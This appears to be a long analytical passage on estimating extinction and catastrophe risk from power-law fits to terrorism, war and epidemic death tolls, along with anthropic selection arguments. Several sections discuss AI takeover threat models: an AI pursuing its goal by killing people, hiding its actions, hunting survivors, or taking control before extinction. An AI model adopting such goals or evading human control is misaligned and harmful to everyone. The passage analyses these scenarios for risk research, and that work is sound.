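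A rival model fits the data about as well. In *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, Clauset and Wiegel (2009) analysed a model in which terrorist cells merge and fall apart. They assumed that the chance of two cells merging is proportional to the product of their sizes, and that an attack's toll is proportional to the size of the cell behind it. These assumptions give a density exponent of 2.5, close to their empirical figure of 2.4 ± 0.2.

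Better policing would have different effects in the two models. In the merging model, the exponent stays at 2.5 however the cells break up, so faster detection would not make the tail thinner. That model also assumes that a cell's death toll depends on its size, which might not hold if a small cell could use AI agents to do the work of a large one.

### When attackers and defenders both use AI

If the planning model is right, the effect of AI depends on the ratio of the two rates. The table shows how often an attack that kills at least ten people would kill far more than ten.

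| Change | Exceedance exponent | Reaches 10,000 deaths | Reaches 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| Planning twice as fast | 0.69 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Planning 50% faster, detection 20% faster | 1.10 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Both twice as fast | 1.38 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| Detection twice as fast | 2.76 | 1 in 190 million | 1 in 63 trillion |

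If planning and detection speed up equally, the exponent stays the same, but the risk may still rise. If plots succeed or fail in half the time, the same people can attempt twice as many. A delay before detection catches up with planning could raise the risk even more. A year in which planning had doubled in speed and detection had not would carry as much risk of a million-death attack as about 2,800 ordinary years with the same number of attacks each year.

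Clauset and colleagues found that the most severe terrorist attacks were about as frequent between 1998 and 2006 as in the two decades before, even though smaller attacks had become more common. They compare states and terrorists to hosts and parasites that evolve together. The finding gives some reassurance, because technology also changed over that period. But those technologies helped people carry out plans, whereas AI could also do some of the planning, so the balance between states and terrorists may not hold.

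The ratio also affects a determined adversary's best strategy. The expected toll of a plot is its potential toll multiplied by its chance of survival, or e^((g − d)t). At the historical ratio, each doubling of the potential toll reduces the expected toll by 23%, so an adversary maximising the expected toll would do best with quick, small attacks. If AI made planning more than 38% faster while detection stayed the same, each extra month of planning would raise the expected toll, and the best strategy would be to keep planning until the attack could get no larger. A fairly small change in the rates could therefore cause a large change in behaviour that a curve fitted to past attacks would not predict.

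*Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, by Clauset and Young, presented an earlier version of the model that also included a maximum death toll per attack. It noted that attacks before 1998 might fit a curve with a cut-off at around 87 deaths, perhaps because of the technology available. For a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, raising the maximum could matter more than changing either rate, since faster planning cannot increase the maximum number of people a weapon can kill.

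A change in the exponent should at least be detectable. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* treats a marked drop in the exponent as a sign that fighters are merging into larger units and that big coordinated attacks are becoming more likely. If AI halved the exceedance exponent from 1.38 to 0.69, about 30 severe attacks that used AI would usually be enough to detect the change. Analysts could learn little from the same data about a group that planned in secret for years and attacked once.

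### Who wants everyone dead

A state at war usually wants territory, security or a different government in another country, and has reason to stop killing once it succeeds. The United States could have kept bombing Japan after the surrender of August 1945, but it occupied the country and helped to rebuild it. A war's death toll is therefore the number of people who died before one side got what it wanted or gave up, rather than the number the winner could have killed.

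Most terrorists also need survivors. Groups such as al-Qaeda and the IRA have had political goals that they could not achieve if everyone died. *How big are risks from non-state actors* counts roughly one terrorist attack a year for every 700,000 people between 2010 and 2019, and most attacks killed nobody. That rate implies about 11,400 attacks a year worldwide. Attacks meant to kill everyone must be far rarer, but if only one in 100,000 had that aim, there would still be one about every nine years.

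In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) say that at least a few of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They are reassured mainly because killing everyone would be much harder for one person than for a group, and few ideologies could unite a group around that goal. They consider three such ideologies plausible: a belief that the world must end so that a better one can begin, an extreme environmentalism that treats people as a disease, and a moral philosophy that would end all life to end suffering. They know of no group that has explicitly adopted the third.

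AI could do work that now requires several skilled accomplices, so a lone attacker would not have to recruit people who might refuse or go to the police. How much this matters depends partly on how much AI helps unskilled people in practice, which researchers have begun to test in biology laboratories.

Even people with extreme aims can want different things. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. The environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of its members. It needed the planet to stay habitable, so it would have had to avoid the most destructive options.

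An AI system might not care about death tolls. IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* lists AI among the agents that might kill off humanity, but notes that it could be hostile or indifferent. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite the argument that even an AI with a trivial goal, such as calculating digits of pi, might see people as threats to that goal and as material it could use. Killing people would then be a means to that goal or a side effect of pursuing it.

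The earlier comparison between one draw and the worst of 100 gives a range for such an AI. If the AI chose among the 100 options for reasons unrelated to deaths, the chance of at least 1,000 deaths would be 0.17%, as for a random draw. If its goal always led it to choose the deadliest option, the chance would be 16%. If the goal ruled out all but the ten deadliest options and the AI was indifferent among those, the chance would be about 1.7%. The strength of the argument from optimisation therefore depends on how strongly the AI's goal is linked to human deaths. Those who expect superintelligence to kill either everyone or nobody usually think that link would be very strong, because people could interfere with almost any goal.

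### Why the groups that sought mass death failed

The best-known group to seek mass death is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse. After losing a parliamentary election, the cult turned to violence. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

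The attack's 13 deaths barely exceed the threshold of 12 that Clauset and colleagues used to define a severe attack. The cult's biological programme was less successful. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) notes that the programme had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation but never produced a weapon capable of mass casualties. He concludes that such weapons may be much harder to make than many people had claimed.

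Aum's persistence is less reassuring. Bleek writes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failure did not discourage the cult. CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a long investigation of the cult's weapons programmes led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, also looked at how the group learned. According to Fox News' *Study*, the investigation found that persistence was the key to making the nerve gas. The article also quotes a line that could describe the planning model: "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error". Trial and error also carries risk for the group. AI could shorten this stage, which would raise the growth rate g, or give investigators more ways to notice it, which would raise d.

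Bleek counts only two known attempts of this kind by non-state groups, Aum's and the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001. If each attempt had an even chance of killing thousands of people, both would still fail a quarter of the time. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that failed attempts may be a poor guide to a successful one, which might look quite different.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also consider how a small group could cause far more harm than its own weapons allow, for example by provoking a war between nuclear powers or sabotaging a mission to deflect an asteroid. An attacker who searched widely would look for such opportunities, and the death tolls of past terrorist attacks don't limit how many people they could kill this way. But provoking a war requires leaders to react in particular ways at a tense moment, and sabotaging an asteroid mission requires an asteroid on course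 for Earth. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the chance of terrorists causing extinction or the collapse of civilisation to be extremely low in the near to medium term.

That judgment depends heavily on capability. *Who shapes global risk* points out that very few groups usually have the power to influence such dangers. States have had the means to kill hundreds of millions of people but have not wanted to kill everyone, while the groups that wanted to lacked the means. The low death tolls of groups like Aum are good evidence that intent alone achieves little, but much weaker evidence about what an actor with both intent and means would do, whether that actor is a group using AI or an AI system itself.

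### Genocides already in the record

Past death tolls include victims of people who set out to kill as many members of a group as they could. One participant in a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* names the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism as probably the worst atrocities in history, and attributes them more to imbalances of power than to fanaticism. Any curve fitted to a complete list of conflicts therefore reflects some deliberate mass killing. Clauset and Woodard concluded that even the September 11 attacks, which aimed at spectacular loss of life, were not a statistical outlier.

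This is a good reply to anyone who treats history as a series of accidents, but it does not show that a worldwide campaign of extermination would follow the same curve. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, roughly two-thirds of those living in Europe and about 0.3% of the world's population. Data on death fractions include only the smaller figure, which depends as much on whom the killers targeted as on how many of their targets they could reach. An adversary that targeted everyone would not be limited by its choice of victims, although it would also face everyone's resistance. And if imbalances of power explain the worst atrocities, an AI much more capable than people would be more dangerous than most past adversaries, even if it did not hate people.

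### Defenders who search too

Defenders can also look for the worst outcome and try to prevent it. In the example with 100 possible attacks, the deadliest had a median toll of 370. If defenders found and blocked the ten deadliest, the deadliest remaining attack would have a median toll of about 50. AI could help defenders examine far more possible attacks than they could by hand.

But defenders must find the same options as the attacker and block them in time. If they missed one of the ten at random, the attacker would still have a one-in-ten chance of keeping the worst option. Blocking an attack can also take much longer than discovering it, for instance when defenders must develop new vaccines or repair thousands of computer systems. As Clauset and colleagues mention, counter-terrorism also tends to leave the most capable groups, because it removes those that fail to learn from others'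 mistakes.

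## What happens to the distribution near the death of everyone

A disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, but a plain power law has no such limit. With an exceedance exponent of 0.62, close to the values for wars and epidemics, an event that kills at least four billion people has a 65% chance of killing at least eight billion. An event that kills at least eight billion would then have the same chance of killing at least 16 billion, about twice the number of people alive. Anyone who extends a power law this far must decide what to do with the probability it assigns to impossible tolls.

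### Three ways to end the curve

In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) compared several endings for the same curve, which Cirillo and Taleb had fitted to epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. Under the plain power law, about one such epidemic in 710 would kill more than eight billion people, the figure Corral used for the world population.

A sharp cut-off discards this 1 in 710 chance and slightly raises the probability of every smaller toll to compensate. If S(x) is the power law's chance of at least x deaths and h is the population, the cut-off changes that chance to (S(x) − S(h))/(1 − S(h)). A lump keeps the 1 in 710 chance and assigns all of it to the death of everyone, as if any event strong enough to kill eight billion or more killed exactly eight billion. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) compares the lump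 to an absorbing barrier, a limit where everything that reaches it stays.

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, proposed the formula 1/D = 1/s + 1/h for a smooth decline. Here D is the actual toll, s is the toll the event would have in an unlimited population, and h is the human population. If h is 8 billion, an event with s = 800 million kills 727 million people, one with s = 8 billion kills four billion, and one with s = 80 billion kills 7.3 billion.

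The table applies each ending to Corral's curve. The sharp cut-off and the smooth decline give exactly zero probability to the death of everyone, so the last row shows the chance of less than one survivor.

| Share of humanity killed by an epidemic above 200,000 deaths | Sharp cut-off | Smooth decline | Lump |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 1 in 220 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 170 |
| At least 50% | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 710 | 1 in 460 |
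| At least 90% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 670 |
| At least 99.99% | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 710 |
| Everyone | 1 in 9 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 710 |

The three endings give nearly the same probability for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, but their extinction estimates differ by a factor of about 13 billion. In Corral's simulations, replacing the sharp cut-off with the lump also raises the average toll from about 18 million deaths to 30 million, so extinction, which has never happened, accounts for more than a third of the expected deaths.

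A curve that looks smooth can also concentrate probability just below total death. Corral showed that Cirillo and Taleb's transformation does this, and when it is applied to this curve, about one epidemic in 5,000 would leave less than one survivor.

Corral thinks even the sharp cut-off is probably too high, because an epidemic spreads through space and rarely fills the whole population. In one simple model, the largest outbreaks grow with the square of the network's size, while the number of people in it grows exponentially with that size, so the curve should start to fall well before eight billion. This argument depends on the harm spreading from person to person, so it would not apply to something that reached everyone at once.

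### Why past tolls cannot settle the choice

In Corral's comparison, the curves that do not decline early are almost identical up to about a billion deaths. He calculated roughly a 1% chance that a list of 72 epidemics would include any larger than that. His calculation assumes that the power law holds from 1,000 deaths upwards, which would put only about three of the 72 above 200,000 deaths. The real list has 25. Starting from those 25 raises the chance to about 12%, but one epidemic that large would still not show which curve was right.

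Below the limit, the sharp cut-off and the lump have the same shape. The 25 recorded tolls are about 4% more probable under the cut-off, but that difference comes from the absence of an extinction, and nobody would have survived to record one. More data of the same kind would not help much. *Dragon-kings* (2012) reports that even with large data sets, statisticians struggle to tell a pure power law from one that tapers off, because the two differ clearly only at the far end.

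Insurers often face the same problem, but they may have other information. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) notes that a policy limit or the value of a building can set the largest possible loss. The world population limits the death toll, but it does not determine how much probability to place at that limit. The 1 in 710 is only the probability left over from the power law. A separate cause of extinction, like the one in the mixture model for AI, could make the probability at that limit far larger without changing any toll in the record.

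Grilo found a steep tail, with an exponent above 4, in the worst years of conflict, when tolls were near 1% of humanity. The population limit does not explain this either. A sharp cut-off at the whole population would raise an exponent of 0.62 only to about 0.66 at tolls near 1%, and to 0.82 near 10%. If the tail of war deaths does thin out near 1%, something other than the size of the population must be the cause.

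Hanson offers a better way to choose between the two models, based on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, an event slightly stronger than one that kills most people will kill everyone, and the lump is the better model. If people differ greatly in where they live, what they have stored and how healthy they are, killing the last few requires a far stronger event. For wars, Hanson used a heavier tail, with an exponent of 0.41, and put the yearly chance of everyone dying at about 1 in 1,000 with the lump and below 1 in 3 million with the smooth decline.

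### Eight billion deaths without extinction, and extinction without them

Grilo defended his yearly figures by pointing out that eight billion deaths would not end humanity if they came slowly enough for births to offset them. The longer a disaster lasts, the harder it is to infer from its total toll how many people remain.

Extinction could also happen without any mass killing, in a way that a dataset of wars and epidemics would not record as a disaster. In *Human Extinction*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) projected what would happen if all births had stopped in 2024 and death rates at each age had stayed the same. The population would fall from 8.1 billion to 4.5 billion by 2064 and 480 million by 2104, and the last people would die around 2134. They think extinction could come sooner, by about 2089, because nobody of working age would be left to support the old.

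*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between mass death, the loss of the ability to reproduce, and completed extinction. It argues that an AI-driven process able to devastate the world's institutions would still need another mechanism to eliminate the survivors.

Forecasters do not always define extinction as the death of everyone. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). On the smooth curve, an epidemic that kills more than 200,000 people has about a 1 in 5 million chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 alive, which is 200 times its chance of leaving nobody. With the lump, the two definitions give almost the same probability.

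### How many survivors humanity would need

Very small groups have founded large populations. Hanson cites genetic studies suggesting that groups of about 70 people settled Polynesia and the Americas. He assumes that 100 survivors living close together could restore today's population and productivity within 20,000 years, but that humanity might need many thousands of survivors if they were scattered and unable to meet. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, puts the genetic minimum at 100 to 1,000 people and notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

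These cases are encouraging, but they are a biased sample because groups that died out left no descendants to study. The founders of Polynesia also knew how to live off the land and sea, unlike most people who now depend on shops and power grids. Rodriguez describes how the more than 100 well-equipped members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived successfully.

Some researchers have argued that the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago reduced humanity to a few thousand people, which would help explain the low genetic diversity of modern humans. But other events could also explain this, and archaeologists have found signs that people in southern Africa and India lived through the eruption without a collapse. Toba is therefore weak evidence about how many survivors a species needs to recover.

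The number of survivors may matter less than whether their population can grow. *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (2025) uses a standard model in which a population grows at an average rate μ with random fluctuations of variance σ². For 100 individuals with μ and σ² both equal to 0.1, the chance of dying out by year 50 is about 1 in 15,000. When μ is positive, the chance that a population of n ever dies out is n^(−2μ/σ²), which is 1 in 10,000 for the same 100 individuals. But human populations cannot grow by 10% a year. With the same fluctuations, which are severe for people, 100 people would have about a 6% chance of ever dying out at 3% average growth and a 40% chance at 1%. If average growth is zero or negative, extinction is eventually certain.

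Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, far above the genetic minimum. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 800,000 people, and Rodriguez considers extinction fairly unlikely even then. If the survivors lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing every group would be about 1 in 3,000. If they lived in 80 groups of 10,000, each with the same chance of dying out, the chance of losing every group would be 45%.

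These calculations assume that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. Rodriguez defends this assumption by arguing that survivors would live far apart and face different droughts and diseases, but accepts that a nuclear winter would affect every group. A shared danger quickly makes up most of the total extinction risk. If there is a 10% chance that something kills every group, the risk of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are.

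### Whether killing becomes harder towards the end

Epidemics weaken as they run out of people to infect. In the standard model, the share of people who escape infection, u, satisfies u = e^(−R(1−u)), where R is the number of people each patient would infect if nobody were immune. Even if R were 10 and the disease killed everyone it infected, about 360,000 of eight billion people would escape. The model assumes that people mix freely, so a larger share would escape in communities that isolated themselves.

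Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, reached a similar view of most threats in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. They concluded that even using all the world's nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and dispersed. They thought a combination of pathogens could be nearly 100% lethal, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

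An agent that keeps looking for survivors removes much of this protection. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, quotes a scenario in which an AI kills most people with biological weapons and then sends drones after the few survivors in bunkers and submarines. Buterin disputes that the biological attack would succeed so easily, since the defenders would have powerful AI too.

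Persistence greatly affects whether a searcher finds every survivor. Suppose 1,000 groups are in hiding and a search has a 99% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is only about 1 in 23,000. If each search instead has just a 50% chance of finding each remaining group, but the searcher keeps repeating it, the chance of finding them all is 38% within ten searches and 99.9% within 20. This assumes that the remaining groups do not become better at hiding and that the searcher can keep operating. Vermeer considers the last condition essential, because extinction would require an AI to keep acting without human support after society had begun to collapse.

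A change to the whole environment would reach people wherever they lived. Vermeer's team concluded that ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles, but that industrial production of much more potent greenhouse gases could leave none. Distance and isolation would then offer little protection, so the distribution would be better described by a lump at the death of everyone than by a smooth decline. The team still thought that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and be able to continue without people.

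*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI could take control long before it could kill everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the country to surrender. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked and use any method. This is a good objection to judging the danger by the difficulty of a single attack, but control does not by itself lead to extinction. Most people in the Netherlands survived the occupation, and the killing that followed the surrender depended largely on whom the Nazis targeted.

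## Why the record cannot contain a human extinction

No historical record can include human extinction. Extinction is an absorbing state, meaning that a species never leaves it, so nobody would remain to write down what happened. Any dataset that people compile will therefore list zero human extinctions, however high the risk was.

If 1,000 planets like Earth each faced a 1% risk of human extinction per century, and another 1,000 faced a 20% risk, about 940 planets in the first group and 260 in the second would still have historians after six centuries. All the historians in both groups would have records without a human extinction.

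The absence of human extinction from the historical record is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories leave anyone to observe them. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* gives the milder example of telephone polls, which miss people without telephones. Historians may fill an ordinary gap in old records by finding a lost chronicle, and Grilo could at least try to correct for missing deaths in early wars, but no archive holds an account of a human extinction.

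### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect leads people to underestimate the most severe hazards. The anthropic shadow is their name for the region of past events so severe and so recent that nobody would be here to record them. Their model has two quantities: P, the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q, the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

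PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The example is an enormous volcanic eruption with P = 50% per million years and Q = 10%. The table applies those figures to 1,000 dangerous worlds and adds 1,000 calm worlds, where P is 10%.

| Outcome after a million years | Dangerous worlds | Calm worlds |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, humanity survives | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, everyone dies | 450 | 90 |

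Of the 550 dangerous worlds that still have people, only 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times the estimate based on those worlds' records. This factor grows without limit as Q, the chance of surviving an eruption, approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore place no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

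The distortion is supposed to affect hazards that could have wiped out humans or their ancestors, that remain uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. Timing matters as well as severity. The asteroid that struck about 65 million years ago left enough time for intelligent life to evolve, so people can study its crater. If an object 100 kilometres wide had struck within the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. Counts of asteroids in space are less vulnerable to this distortion because they do not depend on which impacts Earth's inhabitants survived.

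The effect should be small for catastrophes that leave most people alive. For catastrophes as frequent and as deadly as Steinhardt's rule implies (P = 5% per 25 years and Q = 90%), the model's correction is about 11%. So even if the argument is right, it matters much more for estimates of extinction than for the base rate of lesser catastrophes.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of our species to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Humanity would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years at a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, and a one-in-ten chance at 1 in 87,000. If the count starts with the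 genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the one-in-ten limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

They then tested whether selection could make this record misleading, assuming that only a species with science can work out its own age. If science arrives by chance at a constant yearly rate, selection loosens the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, even if science would normally take billions of years to appear. In a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science before dying out do so early. If extinction occurred once per 1,000 years on average, a typical scientific species would be only about 1,000 years old, so humanity's 200,000-year record is still good evidence against such a world.

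The limits fail if science always takes almost 200,000 years to develop, because every species able to ask the question would then have a long record, however high its risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some people in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have varied a great deal. The limits also fit the extinction rates of other mammals and the survival times of other human species.

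These limits help check the curves for wars and epidemics. At the power law's extinction risk from war, 0.0122% a year, humanity would have had about a one in 40 billion chance of surviving 200,000 years. If that figure is right today, war must be far more dangerous now than it was for most of human existence, which nuclear weapons make plausible. One of Grilo's epidemic curves gave an extinction risk of 0.02% a year. If that is right, modern conditions must have raised the risk from disease to at least 3 times its natural level under the loosest limit, or about 170 times under the tightest.

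### Whether survival is evidence of safety

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. The factor of 5.5 describes how few past eruptions a survivor should expect to find when the true rate is known. A forecaster doesn't know the rate and has to estimate it from the eruptions in the record.

The table of volcanic worlds shows why the difference matters. Survivors who find an eruption in their past are five times as likely to live in a dangerous world as in a calm one, because the table has 50 dangerous worlds with such survivors and 10 calm ones. Someone who learned only that an eruption had happened, and not whether anyone survived, would get the same ratio from 500 dangerous worlds and 100 calm ones. Survivors in dangerous worlds find unusually few past eruptions, but fewer dangerous worlds have survivors, and the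 two effects cancel. Thomas thinks the shadow argument includes only the first effect.

Ćirković and colleagues' own model of repeated disasters supports him. Let α be the chance of a disaster in each of N periods and β the chance that a disaster is fatal. The probability of surviving with k disasters in the past is proportional to

α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) (1 − β)^k.

The last factor does not contain α, so once we know k, survival does not change the estimate of α. If two disasters happened in four periods, the best estimate of α is one in two, just as it would be for a coin that landed heads twice in four tosses.

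*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same point with disasters that kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. People who still have a blue sky tend to have had fewer disasters than average, but they have no reason to adjust their estimate of the disaster rate to account for the colour of the sky.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can say that people could have seen a green sky but could never have seen their own extinction. Thomas replies by imagining Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history. She would exist whether or not humanity did, so she can treat humanity's survival as ordinary evidence that the risk is low. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history and facts about volcanoes. The only important difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

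*Against Anthropic Shadow* describes a version of Russian roulette in which you pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and must play again. If survival were no evidence about which gun you had, you would have no reason to prefer either one. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about one time in 1,000. This is a strong reason to count survival as evidence, at least for anyone basing decisions on the resulting risk estimate.

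On this view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' original limits need no correction. Even if science always took 200,000 years to develop, humanity's survival for that long would still be evidence of a low extinction rate.

The dispute also affects estimates for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid selection effects by using the date of Earth's formation instead of its survival. If such collapses were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and Earth formed fairly late. They concluded with 95% confidence that the average time between collapses is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets at least 4.5 billion years by counting Earth's survival directly. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and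 Bostrom*, Adrian Kent objected that the formation date cannot be used to estimate hazards that cannot stop a planet from forming, such as asteroids. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which could stop a planet from forming.

### Which observers to count

Thomas's conclusion depends on how people should reason about their own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat worlds with more observers as more likely to be the actual one.

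*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies both rules to the Cold War. It compares two worlds that it initially treats as equally likely, one where the Cold War had a 99% chance of causing extinction and one where the chance was 10%. In each, one billion people live before the Cold War, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Under either rule, someone born afterwards should favour the low-risk world by 90 to 1, because survival was 90 times as likely there.

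That result assumes a single inhabited planet. The table extends the example to a universe with very many such planets, all with the same risk.

| Rule | Inhabited planets | Odds that the risk was low |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | One or many | 90 to 1 |
| Self-sampling among everyone who ever lives | One | 90 to 1 |
| Self-sampling among everyone who ever lives | Very many | 48 to 1 |
| Self-sampling only among people born after a Cold War | Very many | 1 to 1 |

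The last row shows the full anthropic shadow. With enough planets, some people are born after a Cold War whatever the risk, and if they compare themselves only with each other, their survival is no evidence about that risk. *Against Anthropic Shadow* objects that this choice of group is arbitrary. The same point in history on different planets could be defined by the age of the planet, the age of life on it or the time since language developed, and the argument gives no reason to choose one of these. The objection seems right, although the wider group is also a choice.

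The 48 to 1 in the third row comes from the doomsday argument, a different argument about observers. If you are a random member of everyone who will ever live, you are unlikely to be among the first few, so a future with vastly more people becomes less probable. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses this reasoning to put the current risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year, about 28 times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' loosest limit on natural extinction. The self-indication assumption cancels the effect by making large populations more probable to the same degree. But anyone who accepts it must also be strongly confident that the universe is crowded, merely because they exist.

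*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a rule that avoids this confidence. Under this rule, a person's evidence is that someone with exactly their memories exists and that they are that person, selected from all observers. Their existence alone then shows little more than that the universe was likely to produce at least one observer. The doomsday effect remains, but the paper describes it as mild, and strong evidence about the future could outweigh it. The effect is a separate reason for pessimism and does not justify ignoring the safety record.

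### Almost no exposure to advanced AI

If the shadow argument is right, humanity's survival is no reason for optimism about AI. Survival would not even be evidence against a 6% extinction risk per decade from every feared technology. The argument removes one reason for a low estimate, but it does not justify a high one. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, goes further and suggests that people probably live in a world where a natural catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could trigger it.

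If Thomas is right, survival counts fully as evidence, but only about hazards that people have lived with. The table treats survival as ordinary evidence and the risk as constant.

| Hazard | Years of exposure | Yearly extinction risks ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 200,000 | Above 1 in 67,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | Above 3.6% |
| Widely used AI chatbots | 4 | Above 53% |
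| Superintelligent AI | 0 | None |

The case of Jill the Martian shows that selection and lack of exposure are separate problems. Her existence does not depend on humanity's survival, so no selection effect distorts her view of Earth. She still could not learn from Earth's history how often superintelligent AI kills everyone, because nobody on Earth has built such an AI. She would need records from planets where it had been built. Settling the philosophical dispute over selection effects would therefore do little to narrow the range of estimates for AI.

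Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. They use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to illustrate how far the risk from a new technology could exceed those limits. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their highest limit. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude disasters that become possible only after people develop a particular technology.

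Waiting for a longer record would help only slowly. Ten years of survival alongside a superintelligent AI would rule out yearly extinction risks above 26%, and much of that evidence would be out of date if developers then built a far more capable system. Accidents and attacks that people survive can provide evidence sooner. Selection barely distorts that evidence unless the events came close to killing everyone.

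## Which kinds of AI harm resemble past catastrophes

Past death tolls are better evidence about some AI harms than others. AI could kill people by familiar means, for example by helping someone start an epidemic, but nobody has lived alongside a superintelligent AI. Steinhardt compared disasters by their causes, such as whether a threat can copy itself. For estimating how likely the largest death tolls are, it is more useful to compare what limits a disaster's growth after it begins, because those limits determine how often a small event becomes a huge one.

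### Four tests for carrying a tail over

A tail fitted to past disasters is a reasonable guide to a new hazard if the new hazard passes four tests:

- **Final cause of death.** People die of the same things as before. If AI helps to start a war, its victims still die from bombs, hunger and disease.
- **Limits on spread.** The same obstacles slow the harm down. Epidemics run short of people to infect, and armies run short of money and recruits.
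- **Responders.** The same doctors, officials and commanders try to stop the harm, and they are about as able to do so.
- **Size.** The death toll in the forecast is no larger than tolls already in the record.

If the cause of death, the limits or the responders differ, the curve fitted to past death tolls describes a different process, and more data of the same kind will not make it apply. If only the size is outside the range of past events, the curve may still be right, but nobody can check it. The table applies the tests to a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity.

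| Harm | Same cause of death? | Same limits on spread? | Same responders? | Is 10% of humanity within the observed range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted war | Yes | Only if AI does not speed up escalation | Yes, unless commanders hand decisions to AI | Not in modern wars: the Second World War killed 3.2% |
| AI-assisted epidemic | Yes | Mostly, but someone could design a pathogen to spread better or release it repeatedly | Yes | Yes: the Black Death killed about 35% |
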